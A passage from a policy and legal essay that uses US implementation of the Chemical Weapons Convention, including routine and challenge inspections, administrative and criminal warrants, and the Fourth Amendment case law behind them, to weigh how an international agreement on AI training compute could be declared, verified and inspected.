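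Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and favor rich ones. He put leading models near 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figure weakens that comparison, since most of this year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they exceeded it at all.

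The burden also depends on what a company must do once it crosses the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and a company that can afford that can afford to file a declaration. Following the chemical rules, an AI law could set a low threshold for declarations and a higher one for inspections. Its penalties would need to be much larger than those in the chemical rules, because a $5,000 fine would not deter a company spending more than $100 million on the 90-day run described above.

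### Could anyone check the declarations?

Kaplan's disclosure also worried people who want international limits on AI. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. That is fair, but efficiency gains will keep reducing that amount.

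Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, makes a broader case against verification in *Regulating AI Development*. He starts from nuclear weapons, which countries have managed to contain partly because building one takes large factories and rare materials that satellites and air samples can detect. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argues that AI leaves no such traces, because the chips are on general sale, the methods are public, and the weights are easy to copy. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks the same as forecasting the weather. He concludes that domestic law can make companies within a country more transparent but cannot restrain AI development worldwide.

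The usual reply is that large data centers are hard to hide. 25,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 35 megawatts, about as much as 29,000 American homes. The electricity supplier knows about a customer of that size, and the cooling equipment and substations are visible from satellites. The research group Epoch AI already maps the largest AI data centers using satellite images and building permits.

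This answers Koonin's claim that there is nothing to inspect, but not his point about weather forecasting, because a power bill can show that the chips are running but can't show what they are computing. Chemical plants pose much the same problem. A reactor making pesticide can look from outside like one making nerve agent, which is why the Convention requires inspections as well as declarations. Koonin's comparison with nuclear weapons therefore makes AI look more unusual than it is.

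His objection gets stronger as training runs get smaller. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,000 H100s could do in three months. The chips would draw around 3 megawatts and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary data center. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 200 chips could reach in five months on less than a third of a megawatt. Satellites are little help at that scale, so a government would have to track the chips, comparing sellers' records with buyers' declarations much as the OPCW can compare exports with imports. Chips that were smuggled, or sold before the tracking began, would be missing from both.

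Koonin supports domestic reporting. He would require frontier developers to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body in confidence. He also thinks narrow international agreements could work, for example on AI systems that design chemical or biological weapons, and considers the Chemical Weapons Convention the better analogy for those. But a specialized model of that kind might need far fewer chips than a frontier model, so it would be even harder to detect early from data centers and power supplies.

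## Routine inspections: consent, administrative warrants and closely regulated industries

To check whether a company's declaration is true, officials eventually have to inspect the site. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In ordinary police work, probable cause means evidence that points to a crime, but a routine inspection starts without such evidence. Congress therefore let plant owners refuse entry to inspectors and gave the government a quick way to get a court order for the inspection.

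### From The Hague to the factory gate

The imaginary Texas plant that raised its thiodiglycol production to 12 tonnes is now open to routine inspection. If the OPCW picks it, the Technical Secretariat must notify the State Department at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive, as it must for any Schedule 2 plant. Under the 1998 Act, as GPO publishes it, the department must then send written notice to the owner and to whoever runs the site within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the plant, the dates, and the inspectors' names and titles.

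The government must then ask for consent. Under the U.S. Code, the owner or the person in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason". A facility agreement between the government and the OPCW may already set the details of visits to the site, but it cannot reduce the right to refuse. If the owner consents, the government doesn't need a warrant. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. The Act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. A manager who fears a fine over a leaking drum or a missing guardrail therefore has less reason to refuse.

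If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, a court order for an inspection that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. For the Texas plant, the government's sworn statement must show that:

- the Convention is in force for the United States, and the plant has to file declarations and is subject to routine inspection;
- the purpose is to check that the plant's activities match its declarations and the Convention;
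- the OPCW followed the Convention's procedures in choosing the plant, which for Schedule 2 means considering the risk from the chemical, the site and the work done there;
- the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year;
- the visit will fall between stated dates and stay within the Convention's time limits, unless the owner agrees to a longer one.

The statement also lists the items, documents and areas that the team wants to search. The judge normally hears only the government's side and "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the statement covers all these points. None of the points concerns the plant's past conduct, so a clean record gives a company no better grounds for keeping inspectors out.

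### When a refusal becomes an offence

The Act also makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry to inspectors or to obstruct them. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who does so knowingly can also go to prison for up to a year. These penalties seem to contradict the right to refuse entry without a reason.

The order of the steps resolves the contradiction. The penalty applies only to inspections "authorized by this chapter", and if the owner withholds consent, the government must get a warrant before it can inspect. Until then, there is no authorized inspection to obstruct. An owner who still refuses entry when officials arrive with a warrant is breaking the law. The Act does not say this explicitly, but punishing the first refusal would also conflict with two 1967 Supreme Court decisions, described below.

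The Act does not directly address an owner who lets the inspection team in and then changes his mind partway through. Officials would be safest treating this as a withdrawal of consent and asking a judge for a warrant.

Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, cites a 1970 Supreme Court case about a caterer who refused to open a liquor storeroom. Federal law let agents inspect without a warrant and made refusal an offence, but it did not let them force their way in. Under the 1998 Act, by contrast, the owner has a right to refuse inspection until a warrant arrives.

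### How many visits a plant can expect

To get a warrant, the government must show that a site has had no more than one earlier inspection that year, so it cannot get a warrant for a third. This limit covers Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites and those that make unlisted organic chemicals. The Convention also caps routine inspections of the two lower-risk groups, Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, at a combined 20 a year for the whole country. Schedule 1 sites have no fixed limit, but the number of inspections must be reasonable given the quantities they produce, the type of facility and the work done there.

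For the lower-risk groups, the OPCW chooses sites at random, typically by computer. It weights the draw to spread inspections fairly among countries and to reflect what it knows about each site.

*The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, a 1998 essay by the Berkeley law professor John Yoo, cites a congressional estimate that more than 10,000 American sites fell into the unlisted category. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would reach the average site about once every 500 years. Visits that rare can reassure other countries a little, but they are unlikely to catch any particular violator.

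### How courts came to accept searches without suspicion

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who would not let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that he could insist on one, but it made these warrants easier to get. Faulty wiring cannot be seen from the street, so a city that needed evidence of a violation in each home could inspect very few. The Court therefore let judges grant warrants if the city had reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit.

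On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the warrant requirement to businesses. It reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector. Because of *Camara* and *See*, the 1998 Act could not fine an owner for withholding consent.

*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) is the closest match to the chemical inspections. Congress had let OSHA inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant, and an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned one away. The Court held that OSHA needed a warrant if the owner objected, but could get one by showing that it had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court expected most owners to consent without one.

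There is an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspections come with it. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
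2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) showed how narrow the exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. It also rejected the city's argument that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that class: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. She found that running a hotel poses no comparable danger to the public. She also reasoned that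 hotels' licensing and hygiene rules were like those for many other businesses, and that counting such rules would turn the exception into the norm.

Before *Patel*, lower courts had treated more industries as closely regulated than the Supreme Court had. Stockton's list of them includes nuclear power, meat packing, day care, massage parlors and strip bars. Some of those rulings look doubtful after *Patel*. But *Patel* did not change the rules for administrative warrants, including those that a judge grants after hearing only from officials.

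### The Justice Department's argument

In September 1996, before the Senate had approved the Convention, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Shiffrin defended the inspections to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), makes this argument about routine inspections:

1. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses, but a business can expect less privacy than a household.
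2. A judge can grant an administrative warrant if officials follow reasonable standards for inspections, even without evidence of a violation.
3. Companies in closely regulated industries can expect less privacy still.
4. Chemical manufacturing is already heavily regulated. Four federal environmental laws apply, to varying degrees, to most of the plants in question, and the Convention would add its own rules.
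5. The OPCW would choose plants by neutral and objective criteria, and only from those that had filed declarations and so knew that inspectors might come.
6. Therefore, if an owner refused consent, the government could get an administrative warrant.

The conclusion is sound, but it does not depend on chemical manufacturing being closely regulated. *Barlow's* allowed administrative warrants for ordinary workplaces, so the government could get one for a declared plant that the OPCW had picked by a neutral rule. Close regulation would matter only if the government wanted to enter without a warrant, which Shiffrin reserved for emergencies.

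It was also the weakest part of the argument. Stockton had concluded four years earlier that existing federal law did not regulate these plants closely enough. An industry counted as closely regulated only if a body of law was aimed at it directly, and general safety or economic rules were not enough. A New Mexico appeals court had already refused to let state environmental officials inspect a chemical company without its consent or a warrant. The Supreme Court's later ruling in *Patel* that hotels are not closely regulated also supports Stockton's conclusion.

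### The critics and the Burger test

The critics concentrated on close regulation because the 1996 bill in front of them, S. 1732, made warrants optional. Yoo pointed this out in his testimony to the same subcommittee, which appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). An inspection without a warrant would have to pass the *Burger* test. Yoo argued that the law would not adequately replace a warrant because no enforceable criteria limited the OPCW's choice of sites. The OPCW did not have to give reasons, and it would choose some sites at random.

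His complaint about random selection is weak, because courts want neutral criteria that keep officials from targeting businesses they dislike, and a lottery does this better than most rules. His complaint about missing reasons is stronger, since an owner who never learns how the OPCW made its choice cannot tell whether it used a lottery.

Rotunda disputed that the chemical industry was closely regulated. He noted that makers of soap and bleach handle chemicals that could go into weapons, but nobody regulates them like gun dealers. He also argued that the Supreme Court had already excluded Dow Chemical from the closely regulated class in a 1986 case about environmental officials photographing a Dow plant from the air. Rotunda reads too much into that case. The Court accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings, but as Stockton notes, the government had not argued that Dow was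 closely regulated and the Court did not decide the point.

Rotunda's comparison with mining is better. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court let federal inspectors visit mines without warrants. The law covered every mine, fixed how often inspectors would come and referred operators to published safety standards. If an operator refused entry, the government had to sue, and the operator could argue his side in court before anyone went in. That hearing gave operators more protection than a warrant would have, because a judge who grants a warrant usually hears only from the government. But while the law covered every mine, chemical plants would move in and out of the inspection system as their output changed.

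Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that he agreed with Yoo's analysis. Yoo divided the *Burger* test into five factors, and Pilon said the inspections failed three of them. But Pilon also rejected the test itself, calling the exception for regulated industries "pernicious to the core". He said it lets the government regulate an industry heavily and then cite that regulation as a reason to search without evidence. He argued that the Fourth Amendment requires an independent person to find that particular facts justify a particular search.

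Congress settled the practical dispute by including a warrant procedure in the 1998 Act. Yoo's 1998 essay compares two 1997 versions of the bill. The House version, H.R. 1590, had no warrant procedure for routine inspections. The Senate version, S. 610, required officials to ask for the owner's consent and, if the owner refused, to get an administrative warrant. The Act follows the Senate version, so a routine inspection no longer has to pass the *Burger* test. The Act also requires the government to give the judge any information the OPCW has supplied about why it chose the site, which partly answers Yoo's complaint.

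Yoo himself had suggested requiring a warrant, provided the judge could really refuse it. The Act leaves judges little room to refuse, although the government would lose if it asked for a third visit in a year or could not show how the OPCW had chosen the plant. Pilon thought a warrant requirement would defeat the treaty, because if American judges could block inspections, other countries could claim the same freedom and inspections would prove little. Stockton had also feared that a judge's refusal would put the United States in breach. Stockton preferred inspections without warrants, by force if necessary, but offered as a fallback a warrant that a judge would grant on proof that the plant was on the list of declared sites. The Act requires more proof than that, but officials can establish most of it from documents, so a refusal is unlikely, though it remains possible.

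Rotunda wanted a traditional warrant in every case, with probable cause and a specific description of what inspectors would search for. For routine inspections, that would require the Supreme Court to abandon a line of cases that began with *Camara*.

### Why a government contract cannot buy consent

The government can also avoid Fourth Amendment objections by making companies give up their rights in advance. Stockton recommended this in 1992 for government contractors and licensees that had scheduled chemicals or did national security work. Each contract would include a clause consenting to inspections under the Convention. The main authority was *Zap v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor who had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts could not object when it did so.

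The report admitted that extending this to every contractor was a big step. Courts require a rational connection between the right someone gives up and the benefit they get. In *Parks v. Watson*, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a city could not make a developer hand over his geothermal wells in return for selling him unrelated land.

Rotunda objected that a company forced to choose between its rights and its business is not really waiving its rights. He asked why, if the government could do this to contractors, it could not do the same to tenants in public housing. He relied on *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which bars Congress from using federal money to induce states to violate the Constitution. The case is weak support for his objection, because a company that agrees to a search of its own premises violates nobody's rights. His concern about pressure is more convincing,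 especially for a company that depends on government orders.

Congress sided with the critics. Section 6712 of title 22 bars requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for purposes related to the Convention as a condition of a federal contract or "any benefit from the United States". The ban therefore also covers licenses, grants and loans.

Congress would have to decide whether to copy section 6712 in an AI implementing act. Without such a rule, the government could quickly bring several frontier developers under inspection, since they sell their models to federal agencies. But a developer could escape by giving up its federal business, and one that had none would never be covered. Officials could also threaten to withhold contracts from a company that had annoyed them for other reasons. If the act provides a workable warrant, the government loses little by accepting a similar rule.

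### Are frontier developers closely regulated?

AI developers are almost certainly not a closely regulated industry today. No federal law requires a license to train a model or regular inspections of developers. California's law specifically targets frontier developers, so it meets Stockton's condition better than general environmental laws did for chemical plants. But it works mainly through disclosure, and a few years of publishing safety plans falls far short of the regulation that gun dealers and mine operators face.

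Congress could try to change that. In *Dewey*, the Court rejected the idea that only old industries can count as closely regulated, giving nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might be too dangerous to exempt from inspection just because its regulation was recent. The danger an industry poses also matters under *Patel*, and the case for an AI agreement rests on the claim that frontier training could be very dangerous. A law with licenses, detailed safety rules and frequent inspections might qualify. But Pilon's objection would be stronger than it was for chemicals, because a single statute would take developers from light regulation to warrantless searches.

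An AI act can avoid this dispute by using administrative warrants, as the 1998 Act does. The usual argument for skipping the warrant is speed. In *Barlow's*, OSHA argued that an employer could fix or hide a hazard while inspectors were getting a warrant. The Court answered that officials could get one before they arrived, without telling the employer.

The 1998 Act is a poor model for AI inspections because it gives the company time to destroy evidence. The company receives advance notice, and the government must ask for consent before it goes to a judge. A chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of an illegal production line in 48 hours, but an AI developer could stop a training run, delete its logs and move the model weights elsewhere in much less time. An AI act should therefore let officials obtain the warrant first and ask for consent when they arrive. It could also make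 it a serious crime to destroy training records after receiving notice of an inspection.

The penalty for obstruction would have to change too. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier example costs $1.2 million a day to run. A fine of $25,000 a day would add about 2% to that cost, so a developer could just pay it to keep inspectors out. A power to order the cluster shut down until the developer admits inspectors would probably be a stronger deterrent.

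### Choosing among a handful of companies

Choosing sites to inspect by lottery works well with hundreds of plants, but with five frontier developers, even an honest draw looks like singling someone out, and the company chosen may doubt that the draw was honest. Selecting by risk is worse, because the company with the most capable model would come first every time and inspectors would have wide discretion over what "most capable" means.

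The mining law suggests a simpler rule, which is to inspect every developer above the declaration threshold equally often. Nobody would then have to choose among developers, and a lottery could set the dates. This would be feasible for AI, though it never was for chemicals. If five developers had four large sites each, the chemical cap of 20 visits a year would allow one visit to each site.

Another neutral rule would require an inspection for every declared training run above a set amount of compute, so the number of visits would depend on the company's own plans. Either rule is easy for a judge to check, but whoever sets the threshold can abuse it. If only one company trains models with more than 10²⁷ operations, a law that covers only runs above 10²⁷ singles out that company, even though its wording is neutral. Setting the threshold in the international agreement would help, because other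 governments would have to accept it for their own developers.

If the act covers rented data centers, the number of sites grows and choosing among them by lottery becomes practical again. Covering them would also raise the question of who may consent to an inspection. The 1998 Act accepts consent from the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the premises. The same wording in an AI act could let a cloud company admit inspectors to a customer's training run without asking the customer.

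### Visits that match the length of a training run

If a run lasts eight weeks, a single visit on a random day of the year has a 15% chance of falling during it. Two visits, the most a warrant can allow at a Schedule 2 plant, raise the chance to 28%. Inspectors following the chemical schedule would therefore miss most runs while they were happening.

This is less of a problem for chemicals because a late visit is still useful. Inspectors can examine the reactors and pipes, take samples and compare stocks with the plant's records. After an AI training run, the chips don't show what they were used for, so inspectors would depend on logs, saved copies of the unfinished model and electricity records. The developer controls most of this evidence, so an AI act would have to require companies to keep it in a form that is hard to alter.

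Inspectors could also visit during the run. The 1998 Act provides part of the legal basis for this because it requires a separate notice for each inspection but not for each entry during the inspection period. A warrant with start and end dates could therefore cover several visits to one run. However, the Convention limits a Schedule 2 inspection to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and an eight-week warrant would be much longer and start to resemble permanent surveillance. A judge would be more likely to accept it if the law fixed the number of visits and gave each one a purpose. The first might confirm how many chips the developer was using, a second on a random day might check that the number had not grown, and one at the end could compare the logs with the declared total.

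Such visits would depend on the developer declaring the run. To have a chance of finding an undeclared run, inspectors would also need to make randomly timed visits to large data centers that report no training.

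## Challenge inspections: another state's accusation and the need for probable cause

Random visits can only cover sites officials already know about. For other sites, the Convention relies on challenge inspections, in which one government accuses another. Every party has promised to let the inspectors in, but the Fourth Amendment limits how the United States can keep that promise.

### The treaty's timetable

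Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each party the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" under another party's control. The requesting party can first ask the other for an explanation, due within 10 days, and take an unsatisfactory answer to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or it can request an inspection immediately.

The request goes to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat. It must describe the suspected violation and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, but the treaty sets no standard of proof. The Director-General checks only that the request has the required contents.

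The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so an abstention helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The request need not give the location, so the Council may have to decide before it knows which site the accuser has in mind.

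Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for American companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), applies them to the United States, where the inspectors would land at Washington Dulles airport. The table gives the latest time for each step, counted from the landing.

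| Step | Declared site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| The government learns the location | 12 hours before | 12 hours before |
| Officials start recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after | 12 hours after |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Inspectors get access | 27 hours | 108 hours |
| The inspection ends | 111 hours | 192 hours |

If the government proposes a different boundary for a declared site, the last three deadlines for that site can move back by 12 hours.

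While they wait for access, the inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may sample air, soil and waste water there, log the traffic and check vehicles that leave, but they may not search people or private cars.

The accused state must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, though it may shield unrelated secrets under the rules known as managed access. Afterwards the Council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council considers making it pay some of the cost.

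### What Part X allows for national constitutions

In 1992, before the treaty was final, Stockton suggested letting a state refuse any challenge inspection that conflicted with its "legal obligations". The final text gives states less room to refuse. Paragraph 41 of Part X requires a state to provide "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations regarding property rights or searches and seizures. A state may not use the clause to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

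The Justice Department relied on this clause when it testified in 1996 that the United States would remain "in full compliance" with the Convention even if the Fourth Amendment blocked a search. That reading is generous, because the clause affects how much access a state must give but doesn't expressly allow it to give none. Article IX also separately obliges every party to permit the inspection. A government that cited the clause and offered nothing in place of access would have a weak case.

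### A criminal warrant for every refusal

If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the U.S. Code requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant. The application must show probable cause and describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

Officials need less evidence to enter a plant that nobody suspects than one that a foreign government has accused, because a neutral rule determines which sites get routine inspections. In a challenge inspection, one government picks one site for its own reasons, so only evidence can protect the owner from an arbitrary search.

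The government must give the judge whatever evidence or reasons the accusing state supplied, the OPCW's information about the choice of site, and any other evidence that a violation "has occurred or is occurring". A violation means any breach of the 1998 Act. Evidence that a company was making nerve agent would qualify, and evidence that it had knowingly failed to declare a plant probably would too.

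### How the Senate tightened the rule

In 1996 the Justice Department said that an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection of a declared site, just as for a routine one. For undeclared sites, it accepted that the Fourth Amendment "may require" a criminal warrant. The Senate's implementing bill, S. 610, as introduced on 17 April 1997, used administrative warrants for both.

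A week later, the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention subject to 28 conditions. The last required the President to certify that the government would obtain a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refused. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave that assurance. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written by an opponent of the treaty, says that Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms forced the language on the administration.

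The bill was then changed to match the Senate's condition. The Judiciary Committee had replaced the entire text of S. 610 by the time it reached the full Senate, according to the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*. The 1998 Act repeats the condition almost word for word.

The Act is also stricter about emergencies than the Justice Department's position. The department had made an exception for "exigent circumstances", such as the imminent destruction of evidence, in which courts let officials with probable cause search without a warrant. Under the Act, the government "shall first obtain" a warrant, with no exception.

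The change matters most for declared sites, where the Justice Department thought a less demanding warrant would be enough. The Act is also hardest to satisfy there, because officials may have less time. Suppose another government alleges that the imaginary Texas plant is diverting thiodiglycol to make mustard agent, and the owner refuses entry. From the time officials learn the location, they may have only 39 hours to assemble evidence of a violation and persuade a judge to issue a warrant, compared with 120 hours for an undeclared site.

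It is doubtful that the Constitution required a criminal warrant. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court said that an administrative warrant can rest on "specific evidence of an existing violation" as well as on a neutral plan, so the Justice Department had a respectable argument that one would be enough for declared sites. If the department was right, the Senate added a requirement that Part X does not excuse, because paragraph 41 excuses a state only for its constitutional obligations. If an inspection failed only because the Act demanded a criminal warrant when the Constitution would have allowed an administrative one, other parties could reasonably say that the United States had broken the treaty.

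The Senate still wanted challenge inspections to be used against other countries. Another Senate condition requires the President to report every year on any steps taken to start such inspections against parties that violate the Convention.

### Can a foreign accusation amount to probable cause?

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argue that the procedure cannot work under the American Constitution. Their argument has five premises:

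1. A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment.
2. A challenge inspection of private property is a search.
3. The accusing state need not supply enough evidence to establish probable cause, and probably won't.
4. None of the exceptions to the usual warrant rules covers these inspections.
5. If the United States turns inspectors away for lack of a warrant, other countries will assume that it is cheating, and the treaty will lose its value.

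They conclude that the Convention is "constitutionally infirm". They were writing about S. 610 as first introduced, so some of their criticism no longer applies. They object to the bill's administrative warrants, which the Act replaced with criminal ones, and to its ban on court orders to stop an inspection, which the Act omits. But the switch to criminal warrants makes their point about evidence more important, because the weaker showing needed for an administrative warrant is no longer enough.

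Nobody seriously disputes the first two premises. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits, and Congress accepted that these inspections are searches when it required warrants for them.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about evidence. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge asks whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. The judge considers everything in the application, including an informant's honesty and how the informant learned the facts. Hersey and Ventura expect a foreign government to send a bare allegation and conceal the spying behind it. They also say naming a site is too vague, because a warrant must specify what officials will search and what they expect to find.

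But this assumes that the judge will see only the minimum that the treaty requires. A state that wants an inspection has good reason to send more, and the FBI can look for its own evidence. *Gates* began with an anonymous letter about a couple dealing drugs. The police didn't have to identify the writer. They checked the letter's predictions about the couple's travel, and the Court found that enough for probable cause. Investigators could check a foreign tip in a similar way, for example against a plant's purchases of ingredients.

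The complaint about vagueness is also overstated. Under Part X, the accuser is to draw the boundary of the site and, if possible, give coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres). American officials could then narrow the search to particular buildings and records.

Some true accusations will still be impossible to confirm within five days, especially if the accuser is protecting a spy. The third premise therefore holds for some challenge inspections but not all.

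Hersey and Ventura are more persuasive about the exceptions. A pen factory or a private house is not closely regulated, and no neutral rule would have selected it for inspection. They also consider the "special needs" cases, in which the Supreme Court let a school search a pupil's purse and let the government require drug tests for railway workers. Those cases involved people and their belongings, and courts had never extended them to whole buildings. But they exclude the chemical industry in a footnote because it is already heavily regulated, so little of their reasoning applies to declared plants.

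To show how other countries would react to a US refusal, they ask how Americans would respond if Iran refused an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights. Most would assume that Iran was hiding something. That is a fair point about politics, whatever the legal effect of paragraph 41. But they go too far in saying that the only alternative to access would be the government's word. Shipping records and samples from outside the fence would also be evidence, and an innocent owner accused of making nerve agent would have a strong reason to consent.

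The argument shows only that a challenge inspection in the United States could fail if the owner refuses and the evidence is thin, not that such inspections are unworkable. Little is lost if the accusation is baseless, but the failure is serious if the accusing state is right and cannot say how it knows.

### The President's power to refuse

Even when strong evidence supports a request to inspect "any facility in the United States," section 6727 of title 22 lets the President deny it after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. This power covers both routine and challenge inspections, and no court has to approve the decision.

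The Convention gives states no matching right to keep inspectors out altogether. Under Part X, a state may take necessary measures to protect national security during managed access, such as covering equipment or closing particular rooms to inspectors, but it must still try to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation. A President who used section 6727 to refuse an inspection entirely would probably break the treaty, even though the refusal would be lawful at home.

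Critics worry that other governments will copy the exemption. While Congress was considering the legislation, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that other countries would "surely exploit" any loopholes the United States created. It added that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the treaty's protections for secrets. A country with something to hide could now cite American law when the United States requests an inspection.

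Section 6727 can reasonably be defended. It requires the President to act "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so it is not meant as a general excuse to refuse inspections. A hostile government might demand entry to a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence site, where even air samples could reveal secrets, and blocking the request would take 31 Council votes in 12 hours. Any government facing such a request might refuse it, with or without a statute. On this view, the section only settles in advance who decides.

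The critics have the better argument about the wording. The power covers every private plant in the country and requires only that an inspection "may" pose a threat. Congress could have limited it to military and intelligence sites, or required the President to offer the OPCW some other evidence.

American law on nuclear inspections handles both problems differently. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to nuclear-related sites, and in 2006 Congress passed a law to implement the American version. If an owner refuses access, that law relies on an administrative warrant, even when the agency wants to resolve a question about a particular site. The national security exclusion is in the protocol itself, so the agency accepted it openly. But the United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, was volunteering for these inspections, so it could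 bargain for an exclusion that most countries did not get. Parties to an AI agreement would probably all want the same exclusion.

### A procedure that nobody has used

The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in 2006 that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere in the world, and no request has become public in the 20 years since. Before the treaty took effect, Kathleen Bailey, a critic whom Hersey and Ventura cite, estimated there would be 120 challenge inspections a year.

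Parties have preferred milder procedures to challenge inspections even when they suspected cheating. The Arms Control Association notes that they have accused one another of it both privately and in public. In October 2021, for example, 45 parties used Article IX to put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, but none of them requested a challenge inspection.

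One common explanation for why states don't request challenge inspections is that they fear finding nothing. A small stock of chemicals is easy to move, and a clean report would help a guilty state clear its name. A request can also expose the accuser's intelligence sources or provoke a request in return. A more hopeful explanation is that the threat of inspection alone deters cheating. That is hard to test, and the threat weakens if governments believe that nobody will ever make a request.

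As a result, no American judge has ever had to decide whether a foreign government's accusation amounts to probable cause, and an AI law that copied the procedure would be adopting a design that has never been tried.

### A secret training run in Nevada

Suppose an AI agreement requires companies to declare every large cluster of chips and every training run above 10²⁵ operations. A rival government tells the agreement's inspectors that an undeclared building in Nevada holds 8,000 H100s and that a company is using them to train a model. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the cluster would pass 10²⁵ operations in 36 days, but the company refuses to let anyone in.

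Under rules like those in the 1998 Act, the government would need evidence that made a violation reasonably likely. Its own files could show that nobody had declared the building. Sellers' records might show where the chips went, and the electricity company could confirm a load of about 11 megawatts.

Showing that the chips were training a model would be harder. Demand from customers using a finished model tends to rise and fall during the day, while a training run draws power more steadily. But a long weather simulation also draws power steadily. The best evidence would probably come from an employee or from staff messages about the run.

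Congress could make the case much easier to prove by making it an offence to operate a large cluster without declaring it, whatever the chips are doing. The judge would then need evidence only that the chips exist and have not been declared.

### Could a judge see the intelligence?

The rival government may know about the building from a satellite, an intercepted message or a spy inside the company. American judges can review classified material in closed hearings, as they do when they approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The owner need not be present, as with administrative warrants, so court procedure is not the main obstacle.

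It is harder to get the accuser to share what it knows. The Senate's conditions, for example, require US officials to remove anything that could reveal a source or method before giving intelligence to the OPCW, and to judge that a leak would do no more than minimal damage. The intelligence agencies must then approve the release. The director of central intelligence could waive these rules only case by case, for vital national security interests. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record argued that American information could still go "a long way" toward helping the OPCW mount effective inspections.

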